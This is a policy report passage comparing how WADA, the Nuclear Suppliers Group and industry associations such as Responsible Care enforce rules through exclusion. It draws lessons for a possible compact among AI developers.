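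WADA told Russia that RUSADA could be reinstated only if the authorities accepted McLaren's findings and gave access to the laboratory. Russia did neither in full, but WADA reinstated RUSADA in September 2018 on the new condition that Russia hand over the laboratory's data by the end of the year and let WADA re-examine stored samples. Many athletes and national agencies protested that WADA was giving up its leverage before it had the evidence. WADA replied that it needed the data to identify individual cheats.

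The data arrived in January 2019, about two weeks late. WADA's investigators compared it with an earlier copy from a whistleblower and found that somebody had deleted evidence of positive tests and planted messages that made Rodchenkov appear to have extorted money from athletes. Some of the changes dated from the weeks before the handover.

Russia used the time to tamper with the evidence, as critics of its reinstatement had feared. But supporters were also partly right, because even the altered data helped sports bodies punish more than 200 athletes. WADA discovered the tampering only because it had a second copy of the data that Russia did not control. An evaluator who relied on test records supplied by an AI company would need a similar safeguard, such as a copy made at the time of the test.

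On 9 December 2019, WADA's executive committee unanimously adopted the review committee's recommendation of a four-year sanction. RUSADA disputed the sanction on 27 December, and WADA referred the case to the court on 9 January 2020 (WADA, 2021).

### The court halves the sanction

The dispute took almost a year. Ariste, of the law firm Gowling WLG, counted fifty intervening parties at the four-day hearing. *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency*, on doping.nl, lists the IOC, the Russian Olympic Committee, the ice hockey federation and two groups of athletes among them. Because penalties could not take effect before the ruling, Russia might have sent a full national team to the Tokyo Olympics in summer 2020 if the pandemic had not delayed the Games until 2021.

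On 17 December 2020 the three arbitrators found RUSADA non-compliant. RUSADA had not controlled the laboratory or its data, which Russian criminal investigators held. Its director, Yury Ganus, had publicly acknowledged the tampering, and the agency's founders dismissed him four months before the ruling. These facts did not excuse RUSADA. The award in CAS (2020) explains that third parties can corrupt an anti-doping programme, so WADA must be able to act through its signatories regardless of fault. Otherwise a government could undermine its own agency and then avoid the penalty by arguing that the agency was powerless.

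The arbitrators agreed that Russia deserved a penalty but made it much lighter.

| | WADA's decision, 2019 | The court's award, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four years | Two years, to 16 December 2022 |
| Athletes | Could compete as neutrals if they showed that the doping and the altered data did not involve them | Could compete as neutrals unless they were individually suspended |
| Kit | No representation of Russia | "Russia" allowed if "Neutral Athlete" was equally prominent |
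| Government officials | Barred from major events | Barred unless the host's head of state invited them |

The court's reasons included proportionality and the need to encourage a new generation of Russians to take part in clean sport. Play the Game (2020), a Danish initiative that examines sports governance, thought the court had accepted WADA's argument but left it much less power to act on it. It noted that Russia could also keep events it had already won the right to host if moving them was legally or practically impossible. The men's volleyball world championship stayed in Russia on that basis until the sport's international federation moved it after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

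Athletes' groups were harsher. Global Athlete (2020), which campaigns for athletes' rights, called the idea of neutral athletes from Russia a "farcical façade" and the court unfit for purpose. Its anger is understandable, but WADA's lawyers had failed to persuade the arbitrators that four years was proportionate. An independent court's findings are harder to dismiss as political, partly because the court can rule against the body that brings the case.

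### Competing without a flag

Under the sanction, Russian athletes could still do nearly everything they had done before. They could enter world championships and the Tokyo and Beijing Olympics, win medals and keep their prize money. According to Sports Integrity Initiative (2020), they only had to be free of any suspension, wear a uniform without the Russian flag and forgo the anthem at official venues.

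In Tokyo the team competed in white, blue and red as "ROC", the initials of the Russian Olympic Committee. It won 71 medals, more than Russia had won under its own flag in Rio, although most Russian track and field athletes had missed the Rio Games. Its gold medalists heard Tchaikovsky's first piano concerto instead of the Russian anthem. Government officials were banned from attending, but Firstpost's *Blow to clean athletes* explained that they could still go as guests of a head of state. President Putin attended the opening ceremony in Beijing in 2022 as Xi Jinping's guest.

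Neutral status is meant to prevent collective punishment. Under the 2018 standard, WADA can allow it for athletes who can show that their country's failures did not affect them, usually because another body has tested them properly for long enough. In 2016 the athletics federation applied a strict version of neutral status and admitted only one Russian to its events in Rio, the long jumper Darya Klishina, who had trained in Florida. Under the court's version, athletes with no individual suspension did not have to prove anything.

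A looser test for neutral status protects honest athletes who lived under a bad system, but it also weakens the penalty on the state. Russia's government wanted medals and prestige, and the loose version of neutral status left it with the medals and much of the prestige. V in the formula from the first section was therefore smaller than the phrase "Olympic ban" suggested.

### Russia's position in 2026

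The court's two-year penalty ended in December 2022, but RUSADA did not return to good standing. WADA found that Russian sports law conflicted with the 2021 version of the Code, and RUSADA disputed this too. Russia changed the law in June 2026, the state broadcaster Vesti reported (Balakirev, *Russian Anti-Doping Legislation Brought into Line with the WADA Code*). In August the sports minister, Mikhail Degtyarev, said he expected WADA and RUSADA to settle their case at the court and WADA's auditors to visit. He said reinstatement was possible that autumn (Balakirev, 2026, *Degtyarev Expects RUSADA's Reinstatement in the Autumn*).

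That timetable slipped. In September RUSADA's director, Veronika Loginova, said that WADA's experts were unwilling to travel to Russia for an on-site audit because of safety concerns (Lenta.ru, *WADA Afraid to Hold an In-Person Audit of RUSADA in Russia*, 2026). On 6 November WADA confirmed that RUSADA was still non-compliant (Teige, *Who Checks Russia's Skiers?*, 2026). Later that month WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said that trust in RUSADA remained very limited (Ushakova, *WADA Says Trust in Russia's Anti-Doping System Remains Low*, 2026). A suspended member can meet most of its conditions and still be unable to return if inspectors are unwilling to visit.

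After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, most federations barred Russians altogether, an exclusion separate from the doping sanctions and much stricter. Only fifteen Russians competed at the 2024 Paris Olympics, as individuals with no team. Those restrictions have been easing. Teige described Russian skiers returning to international competition, and ta3's *Rusi sa môžu vrátiť na olympiádu, WADA však zostáva v strehu* (2026), a Slovak report, covered Russians' possible participation in the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, said "We are not naive" and promised to be vigilant.

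Russian athletes may return to full competition before their national anti-doping agency, RUSADA, regains compliance. RUSADA still works with international federations and with the International Testing Agency, which runs testing for many of them, Loginova told the TASS news agency in July (Life.ru's *RUSADA Will Continue to Cooperate with International Anti-Doping Organisations* (2026)). This keeps some outside testing in place. It also means non-compliance now hurts RUSADA and the Russian government more than it hurts the athletes.

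### The Chinese swimmers and the American dues

In early 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. China's anti-doping agency concluded that a hotel kitchen had contaminated their food. The agency cleared the swimmers without suspending any of them or announcing the cases, and several won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. WADA accepted the explanation and did not appeal. *The New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD revealed the cases in April 2024.

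The American anti-doping agency accused WADA of helping China hide the cases. The rules normally require an immediate provisional suspension for this kind of drug, and the 2018 standard treats such suspensions as a critical requirement. WADA said it had no evidence to disprove contamination, and asked a retired Swiss prosecutor, Eric Cottier, to review its conduct. He found no sign of favouritism and concluded that WADA's decision not to appeal was reasonable. Critics objected that WADA had chosen its own reviewer. Cottier's finding weakens the charge of a cover-up, but it doesn't remove the suspicion that a smaller country would have been treated more harshly.

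The United States then stopped paying its dues. Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026) reports that the country owes $11,425,221. The Biden administration withheld $3.6 million for 2024, and the Trump administration withheld $3.8 million for 2025 and almost $4 million for 2026. The United States also objects to how WADA handled Russia's state doping scheme.

The missing American payment for 2026 is worth nearly 8 percent of WADA's budget for that year. The loss could double, because the Olympic movement matches government payments and may withhold its share when they fall short. WADA ran a deficit of $3.1 million in 2024. It has since cut travel, left jobs unfilled and reduced its research funding. *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reported that WADA's risk committee now regards the agency's finances as its biggest risk.

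Russia also owes money but says it has tried to pay. It believes a bank in Luxembourg may have frozen the $1.27 million it sent for 2023. If so, sanctions meant to punish Russia for the war have also kept money from WADA.

WADA responded to the United States mainly by applying its statutes, which bar countries that don't pay from its board and executive committee. The American representative lost his seat in January 2025. WADA had few other options. It can't find the US government non-compliant, because governments don't sign the Code, and the American anti-doping agency doesn't control the federal budget.

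The IOC has a stronger threat. When it awarded the 2034 Winter Olympics to Salt Lake City in July 2024, it insisted on a clause that allows it to cancel the contract if the United States fails to respect WADA's authority. Canceling would be expensive, because the American broadcaster NBC is the IOC's largest source of income. The United States will also host the 2028 Summer Games in Los Angeles, which would be hard to move now.

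Although WADA can take Russia to court and win, the United States can weaken WADA by withholding its dues. An AI compact that relied on annual dues from its largest members to pay its inspectors would have the same weakness. Collecting dues several years in advance, or setting up an endowment, would make it harder for a company under investigation to retaliate.

WADA has made some progress on the related problem of countries policing themselves. In November 2026, its board approved measures that limit the role of a host country's anti-doping agency in planning tests and choosing which athletes to test at its own Olympics. The Sochi Games had shown that a host could abuse this control.

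### The Enhanced Games

Athletes who reject the Code or are banned under it can now compete elsewhere. The Enhanced Games, a commercial competition that the Australian businessman Aron D'Souza announced in 2023, lets athletes use performance-enhancing drugs under medical supervision. Its backers include the investor Peter Thiel. It held its first event in Las Vegas in May 2026, with swimming, sprinting and weightlifting.

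The money is far better than in most Olympic sports. Organisers offered $250,000 for winning an event and $1 million for beating the world record in the 50-metre freestyle or the 100-metre sprint. In February 2025 they paid $1 million to Kristian Gkolomeev, a Greek swimmer who swam 50 metres in 20.89 seconds, 0.02 seconds faster than the official record at the time. His time did not count as a record because he had taken banned drugs and wore a type of swimsuit that the sport no longer allows. Ben Proud, who won a silver medal for Britain at the Paris Olympics, said when he signed up that he would need thirteen world titles to earn what he could in one race.

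Fred Kerley, an American sprinter with two Olympic medals, joined a rival competition while provisionally suspended for missing drug tests. His case is the clearest example of an outside option. Suspension normally ends an athlete's income from competition, but Kerley could sign with a rival that accepted him despite the missed tests.

World Aquatics, the swimming federation, tried to make rival events that permit doping less attractive. In June 2025 it adopted a rule that bars anyone who takes part in, supports or endorses such an event from its own competitions and official roles. The rule covers coaches, doctors and officials as well as swimmers, and a swimmer can lose eligibility without taking any drug. The federation therefore punishes members for dealing with a competitor as well as for doping.

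The ban is a strong deterrent for a twenty-year-old who hopes to swim at the Los Angeles Olympics. It matters much less to champions who are retired or close to retirement, and the Enhanced Games has recruited heavily from those groups. The Enhanced Games has therefore not drawn most of the talent away from the Olympics, but it has made exclusion a smaller loss for athletes with little of their careers left.

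In August 2025 the company behind the Enhanced Games sued World Aquatics, USA Swimming and WADA in a federal court in New York for up to $800 million, alleging that they had organised an illegal boycott to keep athletes away. A judge dismissed the complaint that November. The company sued under the same antitrust law that would apply to AI companies that agreed to shun a competitor.

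## The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a voluntary association of 48 governments that have agreed on conditions for exporting nuclear fuel, reactors and related equipment. It uses exclusion mainly against buyers. Members are not supposed to supply a country that keeps some of its nuclear sites closed to international inspectors, and for about thirty years this policy and its predecessors cut India off from most of the market. The group has no penalty for a member that sells to such a country anyway, as Russia and China have done despite other members' protests.

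### From India's test to the 1992 rule

India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran with American heavy water (Arms Control Association, *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?*, 2026). India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear-armed states and bars its other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. Seven suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on stricter terms of sale. An older committee of exporters admitted only parties to the treaty. According to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), the suppliers formed the new group partly to include France, which had not yet joined the treaty.

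The group published its guidelines in 1978, with a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and of equipment made specially for nuclear use. Exporting anything on the list triggers a requirement for safeguards in the buying country. Safeguards are the inspections, seals and remote monitoring that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that a country has not diverted nuclear material to weapons.

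At first, safeguards had to cover only what the buyer imported, so a country could open an imported reactor to inspectors and keep the ones it had built itself closed. In 1992 the members agreed to supply trigger-list items to a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers only if it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, present and future. They also adopted a second list, covering industrial goods with both nuclear and other uses, after learning that Iraq had bought such goods for a secret weapons programme. The group's history, circulated as the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes both decisions.

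The group has no formal secretariat or general budget and decides everything by consensus. Each government applies the guidelines through its own export licences, the same tool that some governments now use for AI chips. Members tell one another when they refuse a sale, and a government that receives the same request is expected to consult the one that refused it. This makes it harder for a buyer to get around a refusal by trying another supplier. But, as Reitmann notes, nobody verifies that members apply the guidelines correctly.

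### The response to a breach

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) set out what members should do if a buyer breaks its promises, for example by exploding a nuclear device or violating its safeguards. Members should consult promptly, consider suspending sales in the meantime, and then agree on a response, which could include ending all nuclear sales to that country. If the IAEA's board finds that a country has not complied with its safeguards obligations, the members are to hold an extraordinary meeting within a month. In 2005, after North Korea had expelled IAEA inspectors, the members agreed on a procedure for suspending sales.

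The guidelines contain no equivalent procedure for a supplier. Governments are supposed to have laws that penalize exporters for breaking the rules, but these laws do not help when the government itself approves the sale.

The group appears never to have expelled a member. IDSA, an Indian defence research institute, counts 27 governments at the 1992 meeting. All of them are still among the 48 on the group's May 2026 list, with Czechoslovakia replaced by its two successor states. Because the group decides by consensus, a member could block its own expulsion, as well as any amendment to the guidelines that created another way to expel it.

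### India without imports

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of the 1974 test and later ended it, leaving a power reactor in Rajasthan unfinished. Indian engineers completed it. In 1978 the United States passed a law that barred nuclear exports to countries without safeguards on all their sites, and soon stopped supplying fuel for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. France took over the supply in the 1980s and China in the 1990s, before China had joined the group, so even the reactors that depended most on foreign fuel were not completely cut off.

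After 1992 India could not buy new reactors from the group's members, except under older agreements such as the one with Moscow for two large reactors at Kudankulam. It also could not import uranium for the reactors it had built itself. Most of these were adaptations of the Canadian design, which runs on natural uranium and so needs no enrichment plant. They usually produced about 220 megawatts each, while foreign companies were selling 1,000-megawatt reactors. India's planners had hoped for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the country had less than 3,000.

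India's uranium ore is low-grade, and its mines did not keep up with the new reactors. By 2008–09 the reactors were producing only about half of what they could have at full power, down from about 90 percent six years earlier. Exclusion from the world market was only part of the reason, because better planning could have opened new mines sooner. But a country with access to that market would have imported the uranium it lacked.

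The weapons programme suffered much less. A small arsenal needs far less uranium than a fleet of power stations, and India had built its own reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. It had also built a larger research reactor, Dhruva, which started up in 1985 and produced plutonium without inspections. In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons again.

Exclusion also led India to develop a domestic nuclear industry without foreign suppliers, so India had no duty to admit inspectors to the reactors that industry built. In 2008, inspectors had access to four of India's 17 operating power reactors, and construction of all four had begun with American or Canadian help.

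### The 2008 waiver

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a plan to resume civil nuclear trade. The plan required a change in American law and the agreement of every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In August 2008 several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, resisted the first American draft of a waiver for India. The group adopted a revised version in September, after heavy pressure from the United States.

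The waiver exempted India from the requirement for safeguards on all its sites. Members may sell it trigger-list items for civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards, and they report the sales they approve to one another. India promised in return to:

- separate its civilian and military facilities and open the civilian ones to the IAEA
- sign an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and, in its standard form, wider access
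- follow the group's guidelines in its own exports and help limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing technology
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests
- work towards a treaty to end the production of material for weapons

India's 2006 separation plan covered 22 power reactors that were running or under construction. It classified 14 of them as civilian, to be opened to inspectors by 2014.

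| Power reactors in the plan | Number | Effect of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 1 and 2, Rajasthan 1 and 2 | 4 | Already under safeguards |
| Kudankulam 1 and 2, which Russia was building | 2 | Due to come under safeguards anyway |
| Eight Indian-built reactors of 220 megawatts | 8 | Newly opened to inspectors |
| Other Indian-built reactors | 8 | Still closed |

### Whether the waiver bought more oversight

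Mohamed ElBaradei, who then ran the IAEA, supported the deal as a way to bring India closer to the other countries that work against the spread of nuclear weapons. The number of reactors opened to inspection partly supports his view. The waiver led India to open eight reactors it had built on its own, after three decades of exclusion had led it to open none. The usual figure of 14 overstates the gain because it includes six that inspectors would have seen anyway.

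India also chose which reactors to open to inspection. It excluded its breeder reactor programme, which can produce large amounts of plutonium, and the reactors that made plutonium for weapons. Its Additional Protocol is much narrower than the standard one and mostly concerns reporting exports. Reitmann also mentions the criticism that nuclear material still passes between India's civilian and military facilities.

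Critics also pointed out that importing uranium for civilian reactors could let India keep more of its own scarce uranium for its weapons programme. India had an estimated 190 warheads in 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Expands Nuclear Stockpile to 190 Warheads* (2026), up from perhaps 60 to 70 in 2008. This growth does not prove the critics right, since Pakistan's arsenal also grew over the same years without a waiver, but it shows that opening more civilian reactors did not restrain the military programme.

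The waiver did give India something to lose. India has since bought uranium from several countries, and a deal in July 2026 gave it access to Australia's reserves, the largest known in the world (Mukherji 2026, *Can Australian uranium fuel India’s nuclear future without sparking arms race?*). Another nuclear test would put those supplies at risk, because the waiver allows members to meet and reconsider, though India has reduced the risk by negotiating for the right to stockpile fuel. In the earlier formula, V was close to zero for India before 2008 and is now substantial. India has not tested since 1998, but it had already kept its moratorium for ten years before the waiver.

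The strongest argument against the deal with India is that a government weighing whether to give up its own nuclear programme could conclude that it would do better to hold out until it was too important to exclude. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all had programmes partly closed to inspectors in the 1980s, and South Africa had built bombs. All three accepted safeguards on their entire programmes in the early 1990s and joined the group between 1994 and 1996. Changes of government probably mattered more than export controls, but access to nuclear trade was one of the rewards. India got much of the same access while keeping its weapons and eight power reactors closed to inspectors.

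The reactor count cannot show whether that objection is right, because any harm would appear in other countries' decisions years later. In India itself, the waiver produced more oversight than continued exclusion probably would have. India already had nuclear weapons and a nuclear industry that could survive without imports, so by 2008 it was unlikely to open all its nuclear sites to inspection to end its isolation.

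The waiver also let India trade with members without joining the group. In return for inspections, India could buy most of what members could sell it, but it didn't get a vote. An AI compact could make a similar offer to an outside developer, for example by sharing threat information with a company that admitted evaluators but had no say over the rules.

### China's reactors at Chashma

Pakistan is also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and keeps its military nuclear sites closed to inspectors. When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2004, it had built one reactor for Pakistan at Chashma, in Punjab, and had just signed a contract for another. The guidelines allow such deals because the 1992 condition does not apply to agreements a government made before it joined.

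In 2010 China announced that it would sell Pakistan two more reactors. Mark Hibbs, a specialist on nuclear trade, said the group had to respond to China's "apparent noncompliance" in the way least damaging to export controls (Carnegie Endowment, 2011). China said the sale fell under its earlier agreements with Pakistan and needed no waiver.

Russia had already used this argument to defend exports to India. In each case, Reitmann explains, other members objected that the earlier agreement did not commit anyone to supply anything. Russia's agreement was only a legal framework for cooperation. In 2006 the members had agreed that a government using the exception must produce documents such as commercial contracts, according to Eurasia Review's *‘Chinese Checkers’ At The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. When members pressed China for an explanation, it told them in 2011 that it had informed the IAEA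 in 2004 of its plans for future reactor exports to Pakistan. A plan reported to inspectors is much weaker evidence than a signed contract, so China does not seem to have met the 2006 standard.

The US State Department insisted that the group should decide on the sale. AFPC, a Washington foreign-policy think tank, suggested that China avoided asking because the other members might have refused a waiver for a country as unstable as Pakistan. Going ahead after a refusal would have been an open violation, but by relying on the exception, China kept the matter in dispute.

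In a discussion with Chinese experts, summarised in Carnegie Endowment (2011), Toby Dalton compared the Chashma sale with the American deal with India. Neither met the group's normal criteria. The United States had obtained a waiver first, which gave the other members a chance to attach conditions. But China could reasonably ask why Pakistan should not get what India had received, and the group had no general criteria for granting exceptions.

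China went ahead and finished both reactors by 2017. It also built two much larger ones near Karachi, and work on a fifth reactor at Chashma began at the end of 2024. The IAEA inspects all of these, but the sales removed a reason for Pakistan to open its uninspected sites to inspectors.

China lost no rights in the group. It had announced the sale, so nobody needed inspectors to detect it, but the chance of punishment was zero. Even without China's veto, expelling it would have done little good, because the guidelines do not stop a country from buying reactors from a supplier outside the group. Expelling a large supplier therefore gives every excluded buyer a better outside option. Under the Kimberley Process, an expelled diamond producer loses its legal buyers, but China could have kept selling reactors to Pakistan and to anyone else. It would also have been free of its promise to consult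 other members before making a sale that one of them had refused.

An AI compact whose members agreed to withhold certain models from dangerous customers would have the same problem if it expelled a leading developer.

### China's veto on India

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, and the United States pushed for its admission at that June's meeting in Seoul. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, every member except China was willing to admit India without requiring it to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China argued that the group should first agree on criteria for all non-signatories. Pakistan had applied the month before the meeting, so general criteria might have let in both countries or neither. China, Pakistan's ally, also had a practical reason to resist, since India, once a member, could have vetoed Pakistan's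 application.

In *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2024), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still describes the treaty as the "goal and criterion" of the group's work. That principle is respectable, and critics of the 2008 waiver defended it too. But China's sales to Pakistan make it hard to believe that the treaty is China's only concern.

India has joined three international export control groups that China does not belong to, which shows how much a single veto matters. It joined the group covering missile technology in 2016, the one covering conventional arms in 2017, and the one covering materials for chemical and biological weapons in 2018, according to Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes*.

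Staying outside the group has little effect on India's trade, because the waiver already lets it buy fuel and reactors, but it does reduce India's influence. In 2011 the members tightened the conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology and limited such sales to parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India could not vote against the change. It is still seeking support for membership, and India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms* reported that Slovakia's government promised a "constructive approach" to India's application during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

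Hibbs (2017) observed that the Nuclear Suppliers Group kept great-power rivalry out of its work for its first twenty years, and that its dealings with India were a major reason this changed.

### Russia's place in the group

Russia tested the rules before China did, shipping nuclear fuel to Tarapur in India in January 2001 although 32 other governments had objected, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Says Multilateral Export Control Regimes Too Weak*. Russia relied on an exception in the guidelines that allows a sale to a country without full safeguards when it is essential for the safe operation of an existing reactor. A reactor that runs out of fuel normally just shuts down, and other members thought Russia had given too little evidence of any danger.

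*Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes*, a report by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, called the shipment a "clear violation" and concluded that such voluntary groups cannot enforce their members' commitments. The State Department did not dispute this. It commented that the report had highlighted the groups' inability to make Russia comply, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. Seven years after the shipment, the members legalised this trade by granting India the waiver.

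Russia also kept its seat after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. As in the Kimberley Process, the invasion broke none of the group's rules, and Russia could have vetoed any penalty. The Nuclear Energy Agency, a separate body of mostly Western governments, did suspend Russia that April. But RUSI's *In Nuclear Organisations, Russia Continues to Wield Outsized Influence* reports that a Russian official kept a post there, in a programme where regulators review new reactor designs, and that Russia used the programme to promote its nuclear industry.

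The Nuclear Suppliers Group's members could not agree on a public statement after their annual meetings in 2022 and 2023. They still updated the control lists, technical work in which Russia also has an interest. Reitmann found that governments had become less willing to share sensitive information with members they regard as rivals. This weakens the system of refusal notices, because a government that has not heard about a suspicious buyer may approve the sale. Keeping Russia in the group therefore has a drawback, although the group can still talk to it about its exports.

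Brockmann and Héau report that some American researchers and former officials have proposed a new export control group without Russia. The group could share information more freely, but Russia, which builds reactors in many countries, would have no part in its rules. Individual customers can put more pressure on Russia than such a group could. Finland cancelled a Russian reactor project soon after the invasion, but CSIS's *The Geopolitics of Russia’s Civil Nuclear Exports Four Years into the War* describes the war's overall effect on Russia's influence in the nuclear market as mixed.

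The United States may be the next major supplier to test the guidelines. In July 2026 it signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that could let the kingdom enrich uranium to as much as 20 percent, from which it could reach weapons grade relatively quickly. The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt an Additional Protocol. The 2011 rules normally make one a condition for importing enrichment technology, and the United States had led the campaign for those rules. Signing the agreement did not break them, because they apply to transfers. Before any transfer, the United States is supposed to consult the other members, who could object but could not stop it.

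## Companies expelled from industry schemes

The members of most AI agreements are companies, and trade associations have long tried to make companies follow rules that go beyond the law. Association members rarely hold a veto like the one that protects Russia and China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But associations depend on their members' dues, and a company that dislikes the rules can resign. Some associations have never expelled anyone, while one expelled fifteen companies in a single year. A company's losses from exclusion depended mostly on whether its customers, suppliers or insurers acted on it.

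### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme named Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt six codes covering more than 100 management practices. For example, the codes required each company to have a plan to reduce its waste but let it decide by how much.

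Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association said it would revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the codes. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association revoked no memberships for this reason through the 1990s, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish one another.

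*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. Its data came from the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, and covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large firms that owned about a third of the plants.

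Adding up the pounds of chemicals would have been misleading, because some are far more dangerous than others and large plants emit more than small ones. King and Lenox dealt with this in three steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that a company must report by law. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
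2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit. A plant's score was the gap between its actual emissions and that estimate.
3. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving more weight to the larger ones, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

Companies in Responsible Care polluted more than others of their size and type, and they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in pace was statistically significant in King and Lenox's main analysis but not when they allowed for fixed differences between companies, though that second analysis relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They concluded that the programme had not sped up its members' improvement, and were more cautious about whether it had slowed them down. Meanwhile the industry as a whole cut its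 toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at their old pace.

King and Lenox suggest that the programme worked as a "smoke screen". A company with a poor record could join, change little, and point to its membership as evidence of good practice after an accident. The industry's reputation benefited. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to others after the programme began. Members got at least some of what they wanted from Responsible Care without cutting their emissions any faster.

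The programme's record on accidents looks better. From 1988 to 2001, members' toxicity-weighted pollution was an estimated 16 percent or so above that of comparable plants, but membership appears to have prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions. A company therefore gains less by neglecting accidents, which makes it easier for a programme without penalties to reduce them. AI companies may likewise need little pressure to prevent failures that would drive away their customers, but much more to prevent harm that falls on everyone else.

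In 2005, Responsible Care began requiring outside auditors to certify its members. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared members' plants with similar non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010. It found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the result is discouraging for the White House Accord, which also relies on outside auditors.

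### Associations that did expel members

Other American trade associations wrote environmental codes in the 1990s and were more willing to expel members. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* compares how these associations enforced their codes. The figures for the forest and paper industry come from the American Forest & Paper Association's *Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) Program* (1999).

| Association | Checks on members by 2000 | Members removed |
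|---|---|---|
| Chemical manufacturers | Self-assessment, with an optional outside review | None, though some reportedly resigned under pressure |
| Chemical distributors | Compulsory audit by an outside firm every three years | Several suspended for missing a 1992 reporting deadline; three expelled in 1995 for refusing to submit their policies for review; nine expelled after a 1998 vote for refusing an audit |
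| Forest and paper companies | Annual reports, with an optional outside review | Fifteen expelled in 1996; four suspended and one expelled over the next three years |

The chemical distributors, which store chemicals and deliver them to users, expelled companies that refused to be checked. Expulsion gave auditors access, and lighter pressure was enough to fix most of the faults they found. All the companies suspended in 1992 completed the missing paperwork and rejoined. By April 2000 auditors had made more than 120 visits and found only three companies whose systems were poor enough to need a second visit, and these were given a year to correct the faults.

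An AI compact could copy this division. A dispute over whether a developer's safety tests were good enough might last for months and depend on expert judgement, but the other members can quickly establish whether the developer let the evaluator in.

The distributors could be strict because their suppliers wanted them to be. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, so a distributor with many suppliers faced a different inspection from each. A single common audit was less work for both sides. A group of eighteen manufacturers also paid for extra checks on how distributors handled chemicals in practice, and consulted the results before signing or renewing a contract. Nash calls this "lead industry regulation", meaning that large, well-known companies police the smaller ones that trade with them. She considers ending a business relationship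 a direct and effective penalty, and suggests that companies find it easier to regulate their trading partners than one another.

The distributors' association did not publish the names of the companies it expelled. A customer who never asked for proof of membership would not have known about an expulsion, so the association gave up most of the force of a blacklist.

The forest and paper association expelled fifteen members in the year it made its forestry code a condition of membership. Another ten resigned, citing the code as a reason. The association still had about 200 members in 1999, and some companies that joined in 1997 said the code had attracted them. An agreement among six AI developers could not lose members on that scale and still cover the industry.

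In 2003 Lenox and Nash published a comparison of four such programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) reports their finding that more polluting companies tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who broke the rules.

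Lenox and Nash could only speculate that the expulsions explained the difference, since four programmes in different industries differ in many other ways. Even if they were right, they compared who belonged to each programme, which is little evidence of how any company behaved. A scheme that expels its worst members, or deters such companies from joining, will have a cleaner membership even if no company changes anything. A timber company expelled in 1996 could keep felling trees as before. Buyers would get a more trustworthy list of members, but this helps the environment only if they use it.

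### The suspension of IOI Group

Palm oil buyers used such a list in 2016. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), an association of growers, traders, manufacturers, banks and campaign groups, certifies oil from plantations that meet its standards. Certified oil sells at a small premium. IOI Group, a large Malaysian producer, was a founding member.

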